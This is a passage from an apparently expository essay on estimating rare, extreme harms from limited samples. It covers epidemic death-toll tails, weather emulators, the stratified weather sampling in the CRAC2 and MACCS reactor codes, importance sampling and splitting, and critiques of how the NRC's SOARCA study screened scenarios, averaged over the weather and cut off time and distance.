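Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, then applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the sample mean was 13.9 million deaths and the method's estimate was 20.1 million. Only 25 epidemics were that large, and the estimate of ξ, 1.62, had a standard error of 0.52. Values below 1, which would make the mean finite without any stretching, begin little more than one standard error below that estimate. Cirillo and Taleb tested the result by changing each death toll by up to 20 percent and by dropping up to seven epidemics at random, and they still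 found evidence of an infinite mean.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, replied that the data can't establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted all 72 epidemics well, while a power law fitted acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths. Corral also ran Cirillo and Taleb's two main checks for a heavy tail on random samples from the log-normal distribution, and the results looked just like those for the real epidemics. The list of epidemics is also clearly incomplete, since it contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485. Dropping recorded epidemics at random can't correct for unrecorded ones.

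Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, then criticized the stretched scale. Nothing about how epidemics spread justifies its formula, which concentrates probability near the death of everyone on Earth. Corral showed that the formula works almost the same as a cruder rule, which takes all the probability that a power law gives to impossible death tolls and assigns it to human extinction. With Corral's numbers, that rule gives each epidemic above 200,000 deaths about a 1 in 700 chance of killing everyone, which alone adds about 11 million deaths to the mean.

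Corral then tried other, equally arbitrary ways of limiting the tail. The mean death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Five of the eleven versions gave a mean below the sample mean, which Corral put at 14 million. The recorded epidemics could not show which version was right, because the versions differ mainly at death tolls that no epidemic has reached.

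This objection seems decisive against the specific numbers. Cirillo and Taleb have good reason to distrust the sample mean, but their method can't show that the true mean for epidemics is 1.5 times as high, or even that it is higher. A sample that includes an event as rare as the Black Death may already overstate the mean, as did the samples of the 9 percent of analysts in the earlier example who saw the fatal weather once.

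### Simulating thousands of years of weather

Researchers can now enlarge a small sample of weather by using an emulator, a machine-learning model that learns from past weather and then generates new weather much faster than a physics-based simulation can. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used an emulator called ACE2 to generate 10,560 years of weather and analysed the results for the mainland United States. Each batch of 880 years took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Engineers currently design dams and nuclear plants using estimates of the heaviest possible rainfall that are based on a catalogue of the worst storms observed. Estimates from emulators could replace these.

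With this many years, Paciorek and Cooley could read the 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year daily rainfall at each location directly from the simulation and compare these figures with estimates from extreme value theory. The most common method fits a curve to only the wettest day of each year, and its estimates were far too high in the rainiest places. Many years have no extreme storm, so their wettest days give little information about the far tail. A generalized Pareto fit to the 499 wettest days in the whole simulation closely matched the figures read from it. A century of real records is too short for this approach, because a threshold that high would leave only a handful of days. Both methods worked for temperature.

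Even 10,560 years of data leave some uncertainty. For most locations, the standard error of the extreme rainfall estimates was below 15 percent. At 15 percent, an estimate of 20 centimetres has a range of 14 to 26 centimetres, or two standard errors either way. For temperature, the standard error was almost always below 5 percent.

These margins do not cover errors in the emulator. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026), a summary of the study, calls it a "critical assumption" that the emulator imitates real weather well. ACE2 produced heavier rain and higher temperatures than any in its training data, but it may not produce them as often as the real atmosphere does. The fitted ξ for rainfall was negative at 56 percent of locations, which implies a maximum possible rainfall, whereas earlier studies had generally found positive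 values. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those studies may have set their thresholds too low, but accept that the emulator's tail may instead be too thin.

Tests of AI weather forecasts offer some indirect evidence. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compares six emulators with physics-based models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. The emulators generally caught less of the extreme heat than the leading European model, largely because many produced overly smooth temperature maps.

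Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this weakness comes from asking for a single forecast. Developers usually train such emulators to minimise the squared error, and the best way to do that is to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst one. They therefore compared two emulators that produce a set of forecasts, up to five days ahead, with the set from the physics-based European model. They looked at temperatures in 2022 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45 percent of these were hotter than every forecast in the European model's set, compared with between 9 and 21 percent for the emulators' sets.

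This is strong evidence that machine-learned models need not understate extremes, but weaker evidence about simulations like Paciorek and Cooley's. A forecast starts from real weather that may already be developing into a record event, while a simulation that runs for centuries has to produce those conditions itself, and at the right frequency. ACE2 was trained on 65 years of weather data, and the full record that Paciorek and Cooley compared it with covers only 83 years, so nobody can directly check its estimate of a 10,000-year storm.

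ACE2 is also too coarse for a reactor study. It works in six-hour steps on a grid of one degree, or roughly 60 miles, so it can't show whether heavy rain falls on a city in the hour the plume arrives.

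## Stratified and importance sampling

An analyst limited to 100 runs can use stratified or importance sampling to choose them. Stratified sampling sorts the cases into groups, draws some from each group and weights the results by each group's share of all cases. Importance sampling draws harmful cases more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. With the same number of runs, both methods can cover far more of the tail than simple random sampling, but neither guarantees that the sample will include the worst case.

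### How CRAC2 chose its weather

CRAC2's predecessor, CRAC, dates from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Most users spread its start times evenly over the seasons and the hours of the day, but tests showed that the results varied considerably with the start times used. *Weather Sequence Sampling Method*, part of CRAC2's documentation, describes the sampling method that replaced this one. Experience with CRAC had shown that large numbers of early deaths usually came from uncommon weather, such as rain or a drop in wind speed within 30 miles of the plant, so the designers made sure that every sample included such weather.

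CRAC2 treats each of the 8,760 hours in the year as the possible start of a release and sorts it into one of 29 categories:

1. If the plume would meet rain within 30 miles, the hour goes into a rain category.
2. If it would meet no rain but the wind would slow down within 30 miles, the hour goes into a slowdown category.
3. Otherwise the category depends on the wind speed and the stability of the air when the release starts. Stable air mixes very little, so the plume stays concentrated.

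The program then splits each category, in date order, into blocks of about equal size, normally four, and picks one hour at random from each block. If category *i* contains *N*<sub>i</sub> hours and the program draws *K*<sub>i</sub> of them, each draw gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{N_i}{8760 \times K_i}$$

With four draws from a category of 300 hours, each draw stands for 75 hours and has a weight of 0.86 percent. Four draws from each of 29 categories give at most 116 weather sequences, which fits the figure of about 100 for the 1982 study.

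If 30 hours of the year bring rain at a particularly bad distance, a simple random sample of 116 hours has a 67 percent chance of missing all of them. If those hours form a category, CRAC2 always samples four of them, each representing seven and a half hours.

The average harm also becomes more reliable. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of the harm within category *i*, the variance of the estimated mean is approximately

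$$\sum_i \left(\frac{N_i}{8760}\right)^2 \frac{s_i^2}{K_i}$$

Differences between categories add to the error in a simple random sample but don't appear in this formula. The gain is large if the hours within each category cause similar harm. It can disappear if a very large category contains a wide range of outcomes, because that category still gets only four draws.

CRAC2's designers called their method importance sampling, and Clayton and colleagues still describe the MACCS version as a type of importance sampling. Most statisticians today would call the method stratified sampling because it fixes the number of draws from each group in advance.

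### How the worst hour escapes

CRAC2's documentation states that the method "assures selection of sequences that yield severe consequences". That is a fair claim about types of weather, but the peak consequence depends on a single hour. If the worst hour of the year is in a category of 300 hours, four draws from that category have only a 1.3 percent chance of including it.

The average category has 302 hours (8,760/29), and an hour in a category of that size is as likely to be picked as it would be in a simple random sample of 116 hours. The chance is higher in smaller categories and lower in larger ones. The method is therefore good at finding the peak only if the worst hour belongs to a small category. That depends on how well the designers, who chose the 29 categories largely by judgement, guessed what makes weather harmful.

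If the sample includes the worst hour, that hour is counted as 75 hours, so the exceedance curve shows its harm as 75 times more likely than it is.

CRAC2's rain categories end at 30 miles, but midtown Manhattan is 35 miles from Indian Point. If the first rain falls just as the plume reaches midtown, CRAC2 puts that hour into a slowdown or dry-weather category, possibly among hundreds of fairly harmless hours. This makes it more plausible that the 1982 sample missed the worst weather for New York, but doesn't prove it, because the nearest part of the city is only 24 miles from the plant.

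### From four trials per category to the whole year

MACCS kept the method but changed the categories. According to the *MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System (MACCS) User's Guide* (Chanin, Sprung and colleagues, 1990), it dropped the slowdown categories and sorted rainy hours by both the distance and the intensity of the rain. It has 16 fixed categories for dry weather and between 12 and 24 for rain, whose limits the user sets. In the guide's sample input, the rain distances stop at 20 miles, so an analyst who copied them for Indian Point would have had no category for rain that starts over New York City.

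The guide advised four trials per category for risk assessments. Users could also request up to 8,760 trials from any category, and requesting more than the number of hours in the category ran all of them, so from 1990 onwards users could in principle run the full year. Small samples remained common. *A MACCS2 Single Nuclide Downwind Dose Database for Sandia National Laboratories* (Naegeli, 2003) lists only 78 weather sequences for the 1998 and 2000 versions of the database. The database, which safety analysts used for Sandia's own nuclear facilities, gives the 95th percentile of the dose.

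The current rule takes 12 trials from each category, or 10 percent of its hours if that is larger, and uses every hour in a category with fewer than 12. *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis* (Bixler, Osborn and colleagues, 2014) applied this rule to the Pennsylvania plant and got 984 trials. The table shows how likely each method is to include the worst hour of the year, depending on the size of the category that hour falls in.

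| Method | 10 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 116 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Four from each category | 40% | 4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 12 or 10 percent, whichever is larger | 100% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Every hour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new rule is a big improvement, but it still misses the worst hour nine times out of ten if that hour belongs to a large category. Lyman's shortfall of at least 30 percent came from the older, smaller kind of sample, and the shortfall should usually be smaller under the new rule.

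Wind direction is another weak point. Clayton and colleagues explain that MACCS doesn't sort by it and relies on having enough trials in each category to represent all directions. Twelve trials can't cover 16 compass directions, so a small category may have no trial in which the wind blows towards the city, unless the analyst also rotates the plume as Lyman did.

This matters little for the mean. Clayton and colleagues report that the rule gives a mean within 1 or 2 percent of the full-year result, with larger errors at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Bixler and colleagues needed mainly means, and running every hour would have taken 7.6 million calculations. They instead combined 865 versions of the accident with 984 weather trials each, about 850,000 calculations, and averaged over the weather. Neither reason for sampling applies to an analyst who wants the peak for a single release. An analyst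 with hundreds of releases could use the sample for most of them and run the full year for the worst few.

### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling needs groups. Importance sampling works without them, which helps when a case depends on many continuous quantities and nobody can list all the possibilities. The analyst replaces the true distribution of cases, *f*, with a proposal distribution, *g*, that produces harmful cases more often. If *h*(*x*) is the harm in case *x*, the estimate of the mean harm from *n* draws is

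$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(X_i)\,\frac{f(X_i)}{g(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \text{ drawn from } g$$

The ratio *f*/*g* is the weight, also called the likelihood ratio. A case that comes up 100 times as often under *g* as in reality gets a weight of 1/100. To estimate the probability of a failure instead of the mean harm, the analyst sets *h* to 1 for cases that fail and 0 for the rest.

The estimate is unbiased because *g* cancels out when one takes the average over all possible draws:

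$$E[\hat{\mu}] = \int h(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx = \int h(x)\,f(x)\,dx = \mu$$

*g* only has to give some probability to every case that contributes to the harm. CRAC2's weights follow the same principle, since each is an hour's true probability divided by how often the program draws that hour, so the old name made some sense.

Suppose a power grid fails when the temperature is more than four standard deviations above average, and temperatures follow a bell curve. The probability of failure is about 1 in 32,000 (0.0000317). An analyst who draws 1,000 temperatures from the true distribution will almost certainly see no failures.

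Now let the analyst move the bell curve up by four standard deviations and draw from that instead. About half of the 1,000 draws are failures. For a temperature *x* standard deviations above average, the weight is

$$\frac{f(x)}{g(x)} = e^{\,8-4x}$$

The weight is 0.00034 at the threshold and 0.000006 at five standard deviations. The analyst adds up the weights of the failures and divides by 1,000, the number of draws. The result is correct on average, with a standard error of 6.7 percent. Simple random sampling would need about 7 million draws to be as precise.

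The best possible proposal for estimating *p*, the probability of failure, is the true distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw would then fail and have a weight of exactly *p*, so a single draw would give the right answer. But the analyst would have to know *p* already to build this proposal. For estimating the mean harm, the ideal proposal draws each case in proportion to its probability times its harm. In practice, analysts try to approximate these ideals.

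The effective sample size measures how close they have come. It is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of draw *i*, set to zero if the draw is not a failure. If a few draws have nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is small however many draws there are. In the temperature example it is about 181, so the 1,000 draws are worth roughly 181 draws from the ideal proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows how this number depends on the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

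### How many draws it takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a simple formula for the sample needed. For a rare failure, it is roughly

$$n \approx e^{D}, \qquad D = E\left[\ln \frac{f(X)/p}{g(X)}\right]$$

with the average taken over the true distribution of failures. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if *g* is the ideal proposal and grows as *g* moves away from it. With far fewer draws than this the estimate is usually much too low, and with far more it is accurate.

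If the analyst draws from the true distribution, the formula gives 1/*p*, or about 32,000 in the temperature example. With the shifted bell curve, it gives 4.3. The method only starts to work at these sample sizes, and a precise estimate takes many times more draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the same divergence to calculate another version of the effective sample size, which would be about 233 here instead of 181.

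The formula holds only if the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that doesn't need this assumption. The ratio itself must be small compared with the number of draws for nearly every way of failing, not just on average.

Their formulas also show how much the direction of the shift matters when a failure depends on several quantities, such as temperature, wind and demand. With the failure again a 1-in-32,000 event, shifting the proposal in a direction 30 degrees away from the failures makes the sample needed about nine times larger, and 60 degrees makes it about 800 times larger.

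A proposal that fits the failures very tightly has a drawback too. Beh and colleagues studied the bell curve closest to the ideal proposal, which gets narrower as the failure gets rarer. Even a modest number of draws from it gives roughly the right answer, but it rarely produces the most extreme failures, which have enormous weights when they appear. Beh and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that simple random sampling may converge faster once the sample is large enough for both methods to work.

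### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Suppose the grid also fails when the temperature is more than four standard deviations below average, but the analyst considered only heat. The true probability of failure is now twice as high, about 1 in 16,000. The shifted bell curve produces such a cold temperature about six times in 10<sup>16</sup> draws, so a sample of 1,000 will not contain one. The analyst again reports 1 in 32,000, with a standard error of 6.7 percent and an effective sample size of 181. This estimate is half the true value, but the standard error and effective sample size are the same as when it was correct.

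The estimate is still unbiased. If a cold failure were sampled, its weight would be around 50 billion, and the estimated "probability" would be about 50 million. Rare overestimates balance the many low estimates, as with the fatal weather that most analysts never saw, but here the analyst's choice of proposal distribution made the missing event rarer in the sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives 47 million draws for this case. That is far too few, because the ratio is about 2 for a typical heat failure and about 10<sup>15</sup> for a typical cold one. The condition of Beh and colleagues correctly requires well over 10<sup>15</sup> draws. A simple random sample of a few hundred thousand temperatures would very probably have included some cold failures, so this proposal is worse than simple random sampling.

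Less extreme proposals fail in the same way. If a proposal assigns the cold failures a probability of 1 in 10,000, 90 percent of samples of 1,000 contain none. The same risk exists when researchers use a language model to propose prompts that might make another model fail.

Chatterjee and Diaconis warn more broadly against judging importance sampling by the spread of its own results. They used draws from a fair coin to estimate a total probability they knew to be 1, that of all possible numbers of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. In samples of up to a million, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even where the estimate was badly wrong, because the draws with large weights had hardly appeared yet.

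They suggest looking instead at the largest single weight's average share of the total weight. If one draw typically dominates, the sample is too small. This works well in their coin example, but they also describe a case where it fails. The draws come evenly from a large number of points, say a million, while the true distribution puts half its probability on one of them. Until that point is drawn, the estimate is half what it should be, but the sample passes the check because all the weights are equal and the largest has a tiny share. No check based only on the weights can detect a region that the sample never reached.

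Analysts can reduce the danger by mixing proposal distributions. Drawing half the temperatures from a bell curve shifted up and half from one shifted down gives the right answer with the same 6.7 percent error, but only an analyst who already suspects that cold can cause failure would do this. Analysts can also take a tenth of the draws from the true distribution, which caps every weight at 10. This prevents absurd results such as the 50 million, but 100 such draws still have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding a 1-in-32,000 cold spell. Both precautions are worth their small drawbacks, but neither replaces thinking about how else the system could fail.

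### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting methods don't need a proposal distribution. They suit events that develop in stages, because the chance of reaching the last stage is the chance of reaching the first multiplied by the chance of each further step:

$$P(\text{reach level } m) = P(\text{reach level } 1) \times \prod_{j=2}^{m} P(\text{reach level } j \mid \text{reached level } j-1)$$

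If one particle in a million gets through a thick radiation shield, simulating a million particles produces about one that does. Instead, the analyst can divide the shield into six layers, each of which lets through about a tenth of the particles that reach it, and start with 1,000 particles. About 100 get through the first layer. The analyst makes ten copies of each, gives every copy a tenth of the original's weight, and lets the copies continue with fresh random numbers. Repeating this after each layer means about 1,000 particles enter the next one. The estimated chance of getting through the whole shield is the product of the fractions that got through each layer.

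If the six fractions were independent, the relative error would be about

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{1-0.1}{1000 \times 0.1}} \approx 23\%$$

Splitting follows about 1,000 particles through each of the six layers, whereas simple random sampling would need about 18 million particles for the same accuracy. Splitting's real error is somewhat larger than this comparison assumes, because copies of the same particle share part of their history.

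The method works only if progress through the levels leads towards the event. Suppose the wall also has a narrow duct, and one particle in 100,000 enters it and flies straight through. This raises the true chance of getting through from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. But 1,000 starting particles have only a 1 percent chance of including one that enters the duct, and copying the others deep inside the wall doesn't help to find the duct. The analyst will most likely report 1 in a million, about one-eleventh of the true chance.

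For reactor accidents, an analyst can't apply splitting directly to a recorded year of weather, because the record shows only one way the weather continued after each hour. The analyst would need a weather simulator that can restart from a developing storm and produce different outcomes.

### Choosing hours for power-system planning

Electricity planners have a similar problem when they use models to find the cheapest mix of power plants and wind farms that can meet demand, because running the models on decades of hourly weather often takes too long. A common shortcut is to group similar days and run one representative day from each group, but this can miss the cold, windless hours that determine how much backup the system needs.

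Hilbers, Brayshaw and Gandy, in *Importance Subsampling*, tested this on a simplified model of the British system with 36 years of demand and wind data. When they used single years, 92 percent of the runs gave too little peaking capacity (plants that are cheap to build, expensive to run and needed mainly when demand is high). The typical shortfall was about 20 percent. A system designed with 2004 data would have failed to meet demand for 93 hours in 2010 conditions. Demand peaked as high in 2004 as in other years, but the wind happened to blow during the peak hours. Adding the day of highest demand to the sample, a common fix, would therefore not have helped.

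Which hours are hardest depends on the system, since a calm hour matters more if there are many wind farms. Hilbers and colleagues therefore first ran the model on a random sample of hours to get a rough design. They then calculated the cost of generating electricity with that design in each of the 315,360 hours, which is quick, and used it to rank the hours by difficulty. The second run always includes the 60 hardest hours, plus a random selection of the rest. In a run of 240 hours, each of the 60 counts as one hour, and each of the other 180 represents about 1,752 hours.

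Two such runs took about as much computing time as one run of 20 representative days. The systems designed this way had almost no unmet demand, whereas three-quarters of those designed with 20 representative days failed to meet demand for at least 40 hours a year.

This method always includes the hours that the rough design ranks hardest, whereas CRAC2 draws at random even from its most dangerous categories. It can still miss a hard hour if the rough design ranks it too low, though keeping 60 gives some margin. A reactor analyst could similarly rank all 8,760 hours with a crude plume model, then run the full program on the worst.

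The method takes hours out of order, so it works poorly for systems with a lot of storage, where a battery's charge depends on the hours before. Sampling whole days or weeks would partly solve this. Reusing the same 36 years also can't show how much worse an hour could be than the worst on record. Hilbers, Brayshaw and Gandy (2019), in *Efficient quantification of the impact of demand and weather uncertainty*, estimate margins of error by drawing many new samples from the existing records and comparing the results. They warn that this is unreliable for any result that depends on a maximum, such as the highest demand left after wind power. They suggest letting the model leave some demand unmet at a high cost, so that the result depends on a high percentile instead of a single hour.

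## Scenarios removed before the calculation

Sampling can only draw from the cases that analysts have agreed to consider. Before sampling, they may have dropped the worst accident as too improbable, or decided to stop tracking the plume before it reaches a city. Afterwards, they may average the results for the worst weather with those for mild weather and report only the mean. A larger sample doesn't correct any of this. The NRC's main modern study of reactor accidents involved all three practices.

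### What the NRC kept in 2012

The NRC's 2012 *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* covers Peach Bottom and Surry, the first two plants whose owners volunteered. The NRC believed its older studies had overstated the harm from very improbable accidents and wanted more realistic figures.

Under the NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1*, analysts kept an accident scenario if they expected it to damage the reactor core more than once in a million years of operation. They lowered the threshold to once in ten million years if the containment would fail early or the release would bypass it, because such accidents could do much more harm. They screened by the frequency of core damage because a large release can't happen until the fuel is damaged.

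The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)* defends these thresholds. The NRC wanted to focus on accidents more likely to contribute to public risk, and it set the threshold at a hundredth of the risk allowed by its safety goal. It also argued that probability estimates for even rarer accidents are "highly suspect" because there is no experience to check them against.

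This second argument also counts against screening, because analysts who drop a scenario as too improbable are trusting their estimate of its probability. Suppose they estimate the probability of an accident at 1 in 100 million per year, but there is a 10 percent chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is 1 in 100,000. The weighted average is about 1 in a million per year, which is high enough to keep the accident in the assessment.

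The NRC made exceptions to the thresholds for some less likely scenarios that might do more harm. One of these seems to be an accident at Surry in which coolant escapes through a pipe that leads out of the containment. Figures in an NRC letter (2014) imply a frequency of roughly 1 in 100 million per year for this accident.

The study's best-known finding was "essentially zero risk of early fatalities" at both plants, largely because the accidents develop slowly. The most likely severe accident the NRC considered at each plant was a long loss of electrical power. If the extra emergency measures fail, core damage begins after 9 to 16 hours, and radioactive material escapes after about 20 hours at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. In Sandia's 1982 study, the release began after an hour and a half, which gave people near the plant much less time to leave.

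The NRC modeled each accident with and without the equipment it had required after the September 2001 attacks. It did not estimate how likely operators were to use that equipment successfully, so the results don't show which outcome is more likely.

### Fast accidents and early deaths

Eleven outside experts reviewed the study before publication. *Peer Review of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analysis (SOARCA) Project*, a 2010 draft by Canavan, Clément and colleagues, contains their individual comments. Clément, a French specialist in reactor accidents, noted that the screening had excluded large early releases because they were very unlikely. The remaining accidents could release a lot of radioactive material, but only later.

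Large early releases kill people quickly, so the finding of almost no early fatalities is partly a result of which accidents the NRC chose to calculate. Clément still judged the selection correct, though he would have preferred to screen by release frequency if enough results had been available. Better knowledge of how reactors melt also explains part of the finding, and a better choice of scenarios would not reverse that part.

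The frequency of an accident can be a poor predictor of its harm. In the NRC's *Surry NUREG-1150 Master List of Sequences*, the three most frequent entries account for about 40 percent of all accidents at Surry but only about 1 percent of a nearby resident's risk of early death. The list comes from a 1990 study, and the split might look different with today's smaller estimated releases.

### When many small omissions add up

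Scenarios that are negligible individually can add up to a meaningful risk. The table shows an invented reactor with 54 possible accidents and a screening threshold of one in a million per year.

| | Kept | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 4 | 50 |
| Frequency of each, per year | 2 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| Deaths in each | 100 | 5,000 |
| Combined frequency, per year | 8 in a million | 10 in a million |
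| Expected deaths per year | 0.0008 | 0.05 |

Each accident on the right is one-tenth as likely as any accident on the left. Together, the accidents on the right are slightly more likely than those on the left, and they account for 98 percent of the expected deaths. The analyst reports a peak of 100 deaths when the true peak is 5,000.

Screening results also depend on how finely analysts divide their scenarios. A pipe break with a frequency of 3 in a million is above the threshold, so it stays in the analysis. If a more careful analyst splits it into ten sizes of break, each with a frequency of 0.3 in a million, all ten fall below the threshold and the analysis omits pipe breaks, even though the reactor is the same.

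If an analyst drops *m* scenarios, each with a frequency below *t*, the total frequency removed can be almost

$$m \times t$$

Dropping 50 scenarios at a threshold of one in a million per year could remove accidents with a combined annual frequency of nearly 1 in 20,000. The simplest precaution is to add up the frequencies of all the dropped scenarios and publish the total, with a rough upper limit on the harm. This takes far less work than calculating each accident in full.

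Canavan, who reviewed the choice of accidents for SOARCA, raised the same concern. He informally compared the selection with published risk assessments and found no other accident that should have been included. But he applied the same criteria to each accident separately, so he could not rule out a large group of small ones. He recommended a full probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency and harm of every accident sequence and adds them together. Another reviewer, Gabor, thought the NRC had captured the main contributors to harm, but warned that the results "do not fully characterize plant risk".

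### Lyman and the NRC on "essentially zero"

At an NRC briefing in January 2014, Lyman complained that the agency's staff had "trumpeted" the absence of early deaths in SOARCA, and that their follow-up analysis had since found early deaths in many cases. The NRC replied a month later that the phrase "essentially zero" had never meant there would be no early deaths.

Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues (2014) describe this follow-up in *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis: Overview*. They reran the simulation of one accident, the long power loss without the extra emergency measures, with 865 different sets of inputs. About 13 percent of these runs gave some risk of early death within 2.5 miles. In those runs, the risk appeared in at most about 5 percent of the weather trials, so at most about 0.65 percent (1 in 150) of all the combinations of inputs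 and weather produced this risk.

A resident within 1.3 miles had a 1 in 2 million chance of dying early if the accident happened, averaged over all the combinations. If all of that risk comes from at most 0.65 percent of the combinations, the average risk within them is at least 1 in 13,000, which is much higher than the published average but still low. Lyman was right that the risk is not zero, but it is very small for this accident, as the NRC said.

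The NRC then multiplied by the accident's frequency, about 3 in a million per year, and got a yearly risk of around 1 in a trillion. This is good evidence about one slow accident, but it reveals almost nothing about the total risk of early death at Peach Bottom. Ghosh and colleagues advise caution with any estimate below 1 in 10 million per year, because events outside the analysis could matter more, and 1 in a trillion is 100,000 times lower than that. If a single omitted accident happened once in 100 million years and killed one in a thousand of the nearest residents, it would add about seven times the calculated risk.

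The final version, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Mattie, Gauntt and colleagues, 2016), kept the conclusion that the risk of early death is essentially zero. It still covered only one accident at one plant.

### One best estimate for every input

For its main results, SOARCA used a single best estimate for each uncertain input. Most of the 865 runs released more iodine and caesium than the best-estimate run, so this approach can understate typical releases as well as extreme ones.

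Much of the difference comes from a safety valve that opens and closes repeatedly to relieve pressure in the reactor. In the best estimate, the valve sticks open by chance early in the accident, which generally leads to a smaller release. In many of the other runs, the valve keeps working until the core is overheating, and more material escapes. Ghosh and colleagues describe the data on how often the valve fails in these conditions as "sparse to non-existent".

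Using a likely value for each input does not guarantee a likely result. With the best-estimate inputs, a person living within 50 miles had a 3 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer caused by the accident, but the median of the 865 runs was 7 in 100,000 and the mean was 10 in 100,000.

Ghosh and colleagues started 900 runs, but the program could not complete 35 of them. They attribute this to numerical problems, not to extreme inputs, and they may well be right. The cause of failed runs is still worth checking in any study of this kind. If the most violent accidents are also the hardest to compute, a 4 percent failure rate could remove most of the worst 5 percent of results.

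### Averaging over the weather

The main Peach Bottom results are also averages over the 984 weather trials, so the published spread covers uncertainty from limited knowledge but not the chance of bad weather on the day of the accident.

Bixler and colleagues measured how much this leaves out by dividing the 95th percentile of cancer risk within 50 miles by the 5th, with different sources of variation included.

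| What varies | 95th percentile divided by 5th |
|---|---|
| Size and timing of the release | About 8 |
| Other uncertain inputs | About 6 |
| Both of these | About 14 |
| Weather alone | 9 to 11 |
| Everything | About 42 |

Weather is the largest single source of variation in the table, and it is the one that the main results average out.

The ranges don't simply multiply, because an unlucky set of inputs seldom coincides with unlucky weather. If two independent sources each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their ranges *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> combine as

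$$R = \exp\sqrt{(\ln R_1)^2 + (\ln R_2)^2}$$

Ranges of 14 and 10 would give about 33. The measured figure of 42 is somewhat higher, so the real distributions probably differ from this simple shape.

Averaging over the weather leaves the overall mean unchanged, so it suits calculations of average yearly risk. But it lowers the high percentiles, more so further into the tail. If averaging narrows the range from 42 to 14 and keeps the same mean and bell shape, it lowers the 95th percentile by about a fifth and the 99.9th by about half. It can lower the peak even more. In Lyman's results for Indian Point, which covered a single release, the cancer peak was 18 times the mean over the weather.

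The cancer figures also depend on the assumption that authorities move people off contaminated land and keep them away until doses fall below a limit. A bigger release therefore increases the evacuated area more than it raises doses. The estimated caesium release varied by a factor of 18, but the resulting cancer risk varied only by a factor of 8. SOARCA's results are risks of death to individuals and don't include the number of people who lose their homes.

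### Cut-offs in time and distance

The Peach Bottom calculations stop 48 hours after the accident begins. Clément expected chemical reactions in the containment to keep releasing iodine gas for longer. A 48-hour limit is reasonable if emergency crews can end the release by then, but it can leave out much of the release in a slow accident. At Surry, the release from a long power loss starts at about 45 hours, so this limit would leave out nearly all of it. At Fukushima in 2011, one of the largest releases came four days after the earthquake.

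Limits on distance are harder to notice because analysts report risk as an average per person. In the Peach Bottom analysis, the average risk of a fatal cancer is 2 in 10,000 within 10 miles of the plant and 1 in 10,000 within 50 miles. But the wider circle has 25 times the area, so if people were spread evenly, it would contain 25 times as many people and about twelve times as many would die. Extending the calculation further would probably lower the average risk again but add more deaths.

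SOARCA also left out spent-fuel pools, where a fire could cause harm on a larger scale. These pools can hold fuel from many years of operation, which may overheat and burn if the water drains away. In a separate 2013 study of a severe earthquake at Peach Bottom, the NRC estimated that a fire in a densely packed pool would contaminate about 9,400 square miles and displace about 4.1 million people for a long time, averaged over weather conditions.

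The NRC then had to decide whether to make plants move older fuel into dry storage sooner. Its main cost-benefit analysis included only the harm within 50 miles. A circle of that radius covers about 7,850 square miles, which is less than the contaminated area the NRC had estimated, and a plume doesn't spread evenly over the whole circle. The analysis must therefore have left out much of the harm.

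Frank von Hippel and Michael Schoeppner of Princeton University followed the plumes farther and used recorded weather from several dates in 2015. In a 2017 *Science* article with Lyman, they estimated that a pool fire could displace about 8 million people and cause $2 trillion in damage. They estimated only about twice as many displaced people as the NRC did, and some of that gap may come from different assumptions about the release or about how much contamination forces people to leave. The bigger disagreement was over how much of this harm to count when deciding on the rule.

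Critics also thought that the NRC had studied too few ways for a pool to lose its water. A document published by NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, cites this objection from the analyst Gordon Thompson, who added that the NRC had not considered older open storage racks, which hold less fuel.

### Why probability screening fails for attacks

SOARCA also excluded terrorism. The NRC covers attacks in a separate, unpublished analysis. The exclusion is a little odd because, according to Canavan and colleagues, the project grew out of work on how plants would respond to security threats.

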